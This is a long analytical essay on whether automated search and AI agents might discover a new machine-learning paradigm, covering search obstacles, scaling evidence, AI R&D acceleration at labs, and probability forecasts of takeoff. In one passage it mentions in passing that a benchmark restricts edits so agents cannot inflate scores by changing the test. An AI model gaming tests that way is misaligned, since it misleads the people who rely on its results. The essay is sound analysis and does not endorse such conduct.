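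That last concession weakens the third step. If a model can detect contradictions between theories, it has an error to reduce even when the theories fit the data. It could propose many sets of axioms and keep those that remove the contradiction. Zahavy anticipates part of this reply, arguing that a system looking for simple theories might patch Newton's theory with a hidden planet, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. But a hidden planet would explain only Mercury's orbit. Newton's gravity would still act instantly across any distance, which Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity rules out. A search that checked for consistency could therefore reject the patch, although it might still never propose curved space.

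The sixth step is too broad, because agents already perform ordinary abduction, which means inferring an explanation for a surprising result. When four GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent worked out that a system directory was missing. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test of whether models can infer a hidden hypothesis that explains observed behaviour, and describes this ability as poorly understood. The claim that models can't perform abduction at all needs more support than one case from the history of physics. Zahavy's argument is more plausible if it covers only explanations that require new concepts.

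A different reply is that jumps don't need a special faculty. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* applies the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that knowledge grows through blind variation followed by selection. The paper argues that when a model tries many solutions and training reinforces those that a checker accepts, this is genuine selection and can produce new knowledge. AutoML-Zero reached gradient descent in a similar way, without physical intuition. But selection needs a criterion, and most of the observations that later confirmed general relativity did not yet exist while Einstein was working it out.

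The algorithms from autumn 2026 are the most obvious counterexample to Zahavy's argument, since models found constructions that specialists had missed for decades. Zahavy could answer that the models were given the problems and the axioms and only had to search for a proof. That answer would save his argument but narrow it, because he would be accepting that language models can have very original ideas as long as somebody else has stated the problem.

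His case also applies only partly to machine learning. Einstein had to imagine falling, but the inventors of attention or residual connections did not need a body to think of them. A new learning rule is mathematics that a computer can run, so an agent can test it directly instead of simulating the physical world.

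## Why a search tends to stay near its starting point

Automated searches mostly find close variants of existing learning methods, even when they use no language model. Four obstacles could limit any search, whatever proposes the candidates.

| Obstacle | What happens to a good new idea | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | The search can't express it | A wider space |
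| Evaluator | Half-built versions score badly, so the search drops them | Keeping some candidates for reasons other than their score |
| Proxy task | It loses in small runs, though it would win in large ones | Larger tests |
| Hardware and software | It runs slowly on chips and code made for older methods | New chips and code |

### Ideas outside the search space

Dong and Yang's benchmark shows the first obstacle most clearly. In results that Yoshimura and colleagues collected, three conventional search methods had already reached the benchmark's highest possible score on CIFAR-100. A better search strategy could not have raised that score, but LLMasTool exceeded it by searching outside the benchmark's search space.

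Widening a search space doesn't always help. When Zoph and Le added the maximum and the sine to the functions available for their recurrent cells, the search found cells that were only about as good as the old ones. People also have good reasons to keep a space narrow. In the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, agents may edit only the parts of the code needed to implement any of the established strong methods. This stops agents from raising their scores by changing the test or enlarging the model, but it also excludes any new method that needs a change elsewhere, such as an optimizer that works only with a redesigned network.

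A language model that can write any code has almost no formal limits on what it can search, but in practice it tends to propose familiar ideas, which narrows the search again.

### Evaluators that reward only immediate gains

Zoph and Le called one of their image networks a local optimum, meaning that changing it made it worse. Its error was 5.50 per cent. Adding every possible skip connection (a link that bypasses one or more layers) raised the error to 5.56 per cent, and removing all of them raised it to 7.97 per cent. They report only these two changes, both drastic, so a smaller change might have lowered the error. But a search that accepts only improvements stops at a local optimum, even if a much better design is a few changes away.

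The best controlled evidence comes from biology. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied "digital organisms", small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Programs earned extra time by computing logic functions. When simpler functions were also rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex function. When only the most complex function was rewarded, none of 50 did. No particular intermediate step was essential, and some mutations that were initially harmful became part of the solution. A population can therefore survive a short setback, but it needs some reward for intermediate steps.

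In that experiment, the researchers knew which simpler functions to reward because they knew the target. When the target is an unknown learning paradigm, nobody can list the useful intermediate steps to reward.

### Proxy tasks that are too small

An invented example shows how a small test can reject the better of two methods. Let C be the compute of a training run, measured in units of the proxy run, and let the excess loss be the loss above the lowest that any method could reach on the data. Suppose that

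excess loss of method A = C^(−0.05)

excess loss of method B = 1.5 × C^(−0.08)

B starts out worse but improves faster as C grows.

| Compute C | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 740,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The curves cross where C^0.03 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5^(1/0.03), or about 740,000. A search that uses proxy runs always rejects B, even if those runs are made 1,000 times as large. Repeating the small runs only increases confidence in the wrong answer. At C = 100 million, A would need about 19 times as much compute to match B.

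Gaps of that size are realistic. One of Karpathy's five-minute runs takes very roughly 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) mentions current training runs that use 10²⁶, a billion times as many.

### How much past progress grew with scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which inventions were responsible, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured gains in efficiency by how many times as much compute an old method needs to match a new one.

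One study trained a small Transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the activation function, the normalization or the optimizer. Each modern component gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

They then trained models of between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the excess loss of each type:

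- modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- Transformer without four later improvements: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations. The exponents matter most. Later improvements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent, but the LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an excess loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following gains.

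| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| Other innovations | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. With 10¹⁶ operations per run, the gain over the whole period might have been just 20-fold.

The total is very uncertain, and would range from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the exponents varied by 25 per cent either way. The experiments took only three days on eight GPUs, and Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that scale dependence probably matters a lot, but objects to relying on one paper that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.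 Ho also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, an explanation the experiments did not test.

Forethought argues that the study may even understate the role of scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. But two other studies estimated sevenfold and twentyfold gains at large scale, and both found that the gain kept growing with compute.

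But the Transformer is not an example of method B. Its fitted curve is ahead of the LSTM's throughout the measured range. The curves cross below that range, at about 10¹³ operations, which is roughly a second's work for one of the GPUs in the study. A search on small runs of this kind would have accepted the Transformer but underrated it.

Filtering training text is a clearer case of crossing curves. Forethought cites a paper reporting that removing low-quality text helps in small runs but hurts in very large ones, so small tests would always favour the filter. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because researchers usually abandon a method that loses its first tests. The history of successful methods therefore can't show how many good ones researchers dropped after small tests.

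### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only when they could run on GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, which are an alternative to ordinary image networks but relied on operations that ran slowly on existing chips. Developing a new kind of chip took two to three years and cost an estimated $30 million to $80 million.

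Transformers suit GPUs well because most of their work consists of large, regular matrix multiplications. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a design that trains efficiently attracts better tools and more investment, and its popularity can then look like proof that it had to win. The paper adds that this feedback does not prove that the alternatives are better.

Chipmakers have since adapted their hardware to the Transformer. Attention computes many exponentials to turn relevance scores into weights. Nvidia doubled the speed of that operation between two versions of its Blackwell chips, according to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026). GPUs still bring in roughly 80 per cent of AI chip revenue, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) names two start-ups, d-Matrix and Etched, that design chips specifically for Transformers.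 A search for a different kind of network would start at an even greater disadvantage on such a chip.

The lottery affects a search mainly when the score depends on time. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as the old one, but each takes three times as long because nobody has written fast code for the new method. It would take 1.5 times as long overall and lose a speedrun. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations instead of time, so the Transformer's good fit with GPUs can't directly explain its advantage in their experiments. That fit may have contributed indirectly, since people have spent far more effort on tuning Transformers.

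Software is probably the easier part to fix. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, 2023) found that popular machine learning frameworks can lose more than 40 per cent of their key functions when moved to different hardware, and that the remaining functions may run extremely slowly. AI agents can now write many of the missing functions. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote 481 of 568 basic PyTorch operations for a chip designed by Meta. All 481 passed their tests, and the system can work through the whole set in a few hours. It is designed to produce correct code, not fast code, so a new method would run on the chip but might still be slower than competing methods.

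### Could a search in 2016 have found the Transformer?

Zoph and Le's search for a language network is a good test case for these obstacles because it took place at the company that introduced the Transformer a year later.

No cell in the search space could have expressed attention, which needs access to every word separately. Each candidate was a recurrent cell that received only the current word and a summary of the earlier ones. The cell could add or multiply these and apply one of four simple functions. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, but it would not have found a Transformer even if it had tried them all. The researchers already knew about attention. Their controller used a form of it to choose skip connections for image networks, and the translation system in which they later tested their best cell had attention as a fixed part.

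If the search space had included attention, some half-built versions of the Transformer would have scored well. In tests from 2017, a Transformer with one attention operation per layer scored only 0.9 points lower on translation than one with eight, which scored 25.8. Removing recurrence is harder, because a recurrent network gets the order of the words from processing them one by one, whereas plain attention can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If a search had removed recurrence first, the score would have fallen. Adding information about each word's position beforehand could have avoided the drop, but that addition brings little or no gain in a recurrent network, so the search would have had to keep a nearly useless change until the next one made it valuable.

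Penn Treebank was also an unsuitable proxy, because it has fewer than a million words of training text and Transformers do best with much more. In 2019 Transformer-XL, an improved Transformer, reached a perplexity of 54.5 on it, about the same as the 54.4 of a well-tuned LSTM. Even if a search had found a complete Transformer, it might have scored no better than an LSTM.

Translation would have been a better test, but it would have required a lot of computing. The smaller Transformer of 2017 trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, training 15,000 candidates would have taken 75 days on the 800 GPUs that Zoph and Le used for their image search. Google could have managed that, especially with shorter runs, but nobody knew in 2016 that 12 hours would be enough. Google's recurrent translation system took about six days to train on 96 GPUs, and 15,000 runs of that length would have taken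 about 30 years on the same 800 GPUs.

So the search space alone was enough to keep the actual search from finding the Transformer. A search might have found it if it had included the right parts, tested candidates on translation, and started from a recurrent network with attention, but anyone who chose those parts would already have done much of the inventing.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to correct for small proxies is to test each candidate at several scales and use the trend to predict its performance at larger ones. In the invented example, runs at C = 1, 10 and 100 would show that each tenfold increase in compute reduces B's excess loss by 17 per cent and A's by only 11 per cent. A program could then predict that B will outperform A with enough compute.

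The three runs take 111 times as much compute as the smallest one alone. The compute used to evaluate 20,000 candidates in the search for AmoebaNet would therefore cover only about 180. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors. If B's excess loss at C = 100 were measured 5 per cent too high, a line through the first and last points would give an exponent of about −0.07 instead of −0.08, and the predicted crossing would move from 740,000 to more than 600 million.

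The search that produced Lion saved compute by giving larger tests only to candidates that did well in small ones. This approach keeps the bias, because B would drop out in the first round. Lyu and colleagues guard against the bias by shrinking a test only as far as it still ranks the known methods correctly. This check is sensible, but a new method may scale differently from all the known ones.

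Larger compute budgets also help, even if the search method stays the same. Forethought points out that an idea whose benefit grows with scale becomes easier to notice as runs get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

When the evaluator keeps a search near its starting point, the usual remedy is to reward diversity. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze with many dead ends. Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit led them into the dead ends. Novelty search, which rewards robots for ending up somewhere new regardless of where the exit is, did much better. It also did better on a task in which robots learned to walk.

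A search for novelty alone would mostly find new programs that fail to learn, because the space of programs is unlimited and working learning algorithms are extremely rare in it. Novelty is enough in a maze, where the number of places is limited and a robot that keeps visiting new ones will eventually reach the exit.

Recent systems therefore combine novelty with a score. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps every version in an archive. The probability that a version becomes the next parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of children it already has, so a version with half the score of another but a quarter as many children is about twice as likely to be chosen. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes, instead rates an agent by how well its descendants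 do, because its designers found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to its potential for improvement. This comes close to rewarding a useful intermediate step, but the search has to produce and test the descendants before it can rate the parent.

Yoshimura and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Some of their prompts ask the model to follow its knowledge, some ask it to go against that knowledge, and some leave it very little choice. The more a kind of prompt has helped so far, the more often the search uses it.

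### Whether people face the same limits

Human researchers face all four obstacles. They had attention for about three years before anyone built the Transformer around it. They also test most new ideas in small experiments. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The idea of the hardware lottery also described human research before anyone applied it to automated search.

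People have two advantages over most search programs. They can change the search space mid-project, as the Transformer's inventors did when they dropped recurrence, whereas most programs work within the space they are given. They can also persist with an idea that scores badly if they have an argument for it. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks for decades while other methods did better on most benchmarks, but a program that kept only the highest scorers would have dropped them in the 1990s.

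Most researchers did give up on neural networks, so this persistence belonged to the field more than to the average researcher. Thousands of people with different opinions and separate budgets keep pursuing more ideas than one search with one score. Automated search could copy this by running many searches with different evaluators, which would take correspondingly more compute. It could also retest every rejected idea whenever chips get faster or training runs get larger, which people rarely find time to do.

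## Does the record tell us whether AI will discover a new paradigm?

The history of automated search suggests a short sceptical argument:

1. No automated search has yet produced a new learning paradigm.
2. Past searches are a fair sample of future ones.
3. AI is therefore unlikely to discover a new paradigm soon.

Rebutting this argument would not show that AI progress will jump. A jump requires that a much better paradigm exists, that AI finds it before people do, and that developers can scale it up quickly.

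### No new paradigm in ten years

No published search has produced a new paradigm by the strict standard of the four-grade scale. DoubleAI's code layers come closest, but gradient descent still trains the network around them.

By the same standard, people haven't produced a new paradigm since 2016 either, because the Transformer and reinforcement learning on reasoning were both mostly recombinations of existing ideas. If ten years without a new paradigm showed that machines can't invent one, it would show the same about people.

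A looser standard favours the sceptic more. Three of the landmark discoveries that Astral Codex Ten lists date from this period: the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. People made all three. Far more people than machines were looking for such ideas, so this count exaggerates the difference in ability, but it is still evidence for the sceptic's view.

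The value of a paradigm can also take a long time to become clear. In the same list, 43 years separate the first networks with several layers from modern deep learning. Someone looking for new paradigms in 1990 could easily have left out neural networks. Similarly, a search may already have produced something that people will recognize only later.

### Future searches will not resemble past ones

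Most past searches could not have found a new paradigm. An architecture search that arranges convolutions cannot return a replacement for gradient descent, so its failure to do so is no evidence about searches that could. AutoML-Zero could express other learning rules, and so can language models that write any code, but researchers have been using language models this way for only about three years. The limits of past searches remove much of the evidence that AI will not discover a new paradigm, but they provide no evidence that it will.

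The searchers are also improving quickly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

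The public evidence for this comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

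Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, it must have grown 2.5-fold. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
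2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence, and the square root in the second step comes from a deliberately simple model.

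Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI deserves less than half of the credit. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, since they would otherwise wait for results. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples the computing power for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast. One could reply that AI caused the additional speedup too, since the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it worth having. Tadepalli's point still matters for the search for a paradigm, because if only large experiments can show which ideas are good, agents that produce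 ten times as many ideas will mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

### Faster work in familiar directions

These figures measure how fast research moves, not how far it strays from existing methods. OpenAI's data are broken down more finely by kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work.

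Choosing what to study is the part of research most relevant to a new paradigm. OpenAI classified its agents' work between January and August 2026 by stage of research. The agents' role grew at every technical stage, but they still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The scarcity of planning may reflect what researchers chose to delegate as much as what agents can do.

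In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with people by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better choice, and above it people are. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make the NanoGPT speedrun 1 per cent faster. The estimate of hours comes from interviews with two prolific contributors and from a language model's reading of the code changes.

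METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, found no improvement that held up on retesting, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with an improvement of about 1 per cent, and Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, with an improvement of about 1.5 per cent. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

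METR roughly estimates that people had put $250,000 of labour into the contest, so even $3,300 is little more than 1 per cent of the total. It also estimated that an invented change took people about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent of speedup as an imported one. Inventions therefore tend to need the large budgets at which agents still lose to people. But these models are no longer the strongest, and the horizon rose from zero to thousands of dollars in about a year.

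Another METR measurement suggests that agents will soon handle much longer projects. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best public models have a horizon of about 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) in less than ten months and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) in less than two years.

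That extrapolation covers tasks with checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object centrally that there is a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. Their evidence on open-ended tasks is mainly the two rejected papers from the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues, who ran those evaluations, plan to repeat them with more questions and with Fable 5 and Opus 5. If the new agents also fail, the sceptic can keep a narrower version of the fair-sample premise, that future searches will be much faster than past ones but no better at deciding where to look.

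### What a laboratory might keep secret

METR's assessment also shows how little outsiders can see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details might help rival developers move faster. That reason would apply to a new learning paradigm more than to almost anything else.

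Public and private accounts already differ on less important matters. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but think those models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

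The sceptic therefore knows only that nobody has published a new paradigm. How much this silence proves depends on how likely a discovery would be to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory has found one. If outsiders would have heard about a real discovery with 90 per cent probability, their not having heard lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1 per cent

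If they would have heard with only 40 per cent probability, the chance falls only to 6.3 per cent.

A successful paradigm would be hard to hide for long, because a company would want to sell products based on it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. The model visibly worked differently, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results. Employees also change jobs and take ideas with them. An early version that does worse than existing models would be easier to keep secret, since no product would reveal it and it might seem too unimpressive to leak.

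Laboratories have probably also run many searches that found nothing and were never reported. Those failures would support the sceptic's view, so the unpublished evidence doesn't all favour one side.

### A forecast by Laplace's rule

A simple way to turn a run of failures into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

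m / (n + m + 1)

Suppose each of the ten years since 2016 counts as one failed trial. The chance of failure next year is then 11/12. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 12/13, and so on. The chance that all five of the next years fail is

11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15 × 15/16 = 11/16

which leaves a 5/16, or 31 per cent, chance of a new paradigm within five years.

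But agents now do far more searching in a year than anyone did in 2016, so one could count effort instead of years. If we divide all past effort into ten equal units and suppose that ten times as much is still to come, there are ten failures and 100 future trials, and the chance of success is 100/111, or 90 per cent.

The table adds two other ways of counting. One starts in 1987, with Schmidhuber's thesis. The other counts each tenfold increase in total effort as one trial, which would make sense if ideas become steadily harder to find. The figure of three such increases so far is only an illustrative assumption.

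| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials to come | Chance of a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year, starting in 2016 | 10 | 5 | 5/16 = 31% |
| A year, starting in 1987 | 39 | 5 | 5/45 = 11% |
| A unit of effort | 10 | 100 | 100/111 = 90% |
| A tenfold increase in effort | 3 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% |

None of these figures is a forecast. They depend almost entirely on the ratio of future trials to past ones. If that ratio is r and the trials are small, the rule gives roughly r / (1 + r). Five more years after ten years of trials gives a ratio of 0.5 and a probability of 33 per cent, while ten times the past effort gives 91 per cent. The gap between 31 and 90 per cent therefore comes from an assumption about what makes discoveries happen. The higher figure assumes that each unit of new effort is as likely to succeed as a unit of past effort, which would be false if agents mostly repeated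 the same kinds of experiment. It also doesn't specify when the extra effort would be completed. At ten times the average past rate, that would take ten years.

The rule's starting assumption, that every success rate is equally likely, is also doubtful because it gives the first year a 50 per cent chance of success. In 2016 the rule would have put the chance of a new paradigm by 2026 at 10/11, or 91 per cent, which few researchers would have believed.

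The rule also takes no account of the possibility that there is nothing to find. Suppose someone in 2016 gave even odds that no search of this kind could ever succeed, and otherwise accepted Laplace's assumption. Ten years of failure would have raised the probability that search can't succeed from 1/2 to 11/12. The forecast for the next five years would then be

1/12 × 5/16 = 2.6 per cent

and the forecast by effort would fall from 90 to 7.5 per cent. Changing one prior belief matters more here than anything in the record.

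### Alexander's version of the calculation

Scott Alexander reaches a similar number by a different route in Astral Codex Ten. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance came T years ago, the chance of still waiting after another t years is

T / (T + t)

Language models and the Transformer were nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within about five.

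This is nearly the same arithmetic as Laplace's rule, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. It also forecasts a different event, since it covers discoveries by people as well as by AI and includes advances like the Transformer, which is not a new paradigm on the four-grade scale. The result also depends on which advance it counts from. Counting from chain of thought in 2024, two years before the forecast, would give a 25 per cent chance within eight months.

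Alexander considers the objection that easy ideas run out, and replies that fields also gain researchers, which has usually kept the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast, and AI systems will add to it, so Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests. The calculation is meant to answer people who think the need for a new paradigm puts human-level AI far in the future. It does that well, because a 25 per cent chance of one within three to five years is too large to ignore, but it gives no reason to think that AI will make the discovery.

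### Does a much better paradigm exist?

The human brain is the main reason to think there is a new paradigm to discover. By the age of about 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Moonshot's first large model trained with Muon was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. People therefore seem to learn in a way that gets much more out of each example.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the most capable future systems to work in a brain-like way that differs fundamentally from language models. He thinks much of the brain runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that researchers have not yet worked out. Once they do, in his view, a system that looks unimpressive could become superhuman with surprisingly little further research or computing power.

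The comparison with children has weaknesses. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared their brains to learn. Byrnes's side can reply that the human genome is far too small to store much of what an adult knows, so adults must learn most of it. But a method that needs less data might still need more computing power on existing chips, which would give developers less reason to prefer it.

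Alexander draws a different conclusion from the example of the brain. He argues that the brain is a neural network and that deep learning seems a reasonable way for a computer to imitate how the brain learns, so a system as capable as a person will probably use deep learning. On this view, the brain shows that better learning is possible, but not that it requires a new paradigm.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models are enough. The Decoder reports that a growing number of them consider the approach a dead end and want new architectures. But Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that Transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning are the fundamentals for the next decade and more. He could be right that nothing else is necessary even if something much better exists.

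Confident expert opinion is a weak guide to whether AI will discover a new paradigm, as the October result on integer multiplication showed. But we could also make too much of such a discovery, since the new multiplication method is better only in theory. A jump in AI progress needs a paradigm that is much better on real machines.

### Would AI find it before people do?

In a simple model, people and AI race to find a new paradigm, and each side's chance of success stays the same from year to year. If people alone would need 20 years on average and AI alone would need 10, AI has a two in three chance of finding one first. The record gives little basis for estimating either number. By the strict standard, neither side has succeeded since 2016, and a wait that long is compatible with almost any ratio between the two numbers.

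Kapoor and colleagues give the best reason to think that people are still ahead. Finding a new paradigm is an open-ended problem, and agents have done badly on such problems. They still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace of change in society.

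The autumn's proofs are the best evidence that AI will discover a new paradigm, but the models were given the statements they had to prove. Nobody can yet give an agent a precise statement of the new paradigm and ask it to work out the details.

Laboratories may not ask agents to look for a new paradigm. Alexander thinks that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. The same incentive would lead them to assign agents to improving current models. But agents make unlikely ideas cheaper to test. According to Udinmwen, some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A company with that kind of budget could spend a small share of it on such ideas without slowing its main work.

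The most likely outcome may be that people and AI discover a new paradigm together. A person might suggest a direction, agents run thousands of experiments, and another person notice that one odd result matters. The effect on AI progress would be the same whoever received the credit. Whether people or AI find the paradigm first matters mainly to the claim that automating research will itself cause the jump. In Byrnes's scenario, for instance, people could make the crucial discovery without much help from AI.

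### Could developers scale it quickly?

Alexander expects them to. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. A company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could immediately train very large models with it.

The main objection is that a new method may run badly on the chips developers already have, a problem known as the hardware lottery. Even Muon, which runs on ordinary GPUs, took about 18 months to reach DeepSeek's model. A more radical method would probably need more adjustment, though agents can now do much of the programming. The problem wouldn't matter in Byrnes's scenario if the new method needed so little computing power that it could run inefficiently on existing chips.

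The faster ordinary progress is, the smaller a jump from a new paradigm would look. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, which is about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a paradigm that improved efficiency tenfold would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress, and one that improved it a thousandfold would equal about seven and a half. If the pace of ordinary progress doubled, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the same discoveries would equal half as many years.

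Most models of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, leave such discoveries out. They treat algorithmic progress as a smooth increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it). Cotra and Tadepalli both use models of this kind. The assumption is reasonable if progress consists of many small improvements, since their irregular timing averages out. It works less well if most of the progress comes from a few large ideas, possibly including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

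On three of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found that two separate trends fitted the data best, with reasoning models bringing a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and other curves also fitted some of the individual measures well. A smooth curve fitted to earlier data would probably have missed the change, but the change did not require a new paradigm, because reinforcement learning on reasoning recombined existing methods.

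Alexander expects a new paradigm to make even less difference to the trend. He thinks that if language models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will continue from where language models left off, at about the same rate and without a jump.

Forecasts of a very fast takeoff don't depend on a new paradigm either. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations often fail, and Cotra's own argument includes new ideas becoming harder to find. But forecasters have recently underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even if the sceptic is right that AI won't discover a new paradigm soon,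 they could be wrong to expect slow progress.
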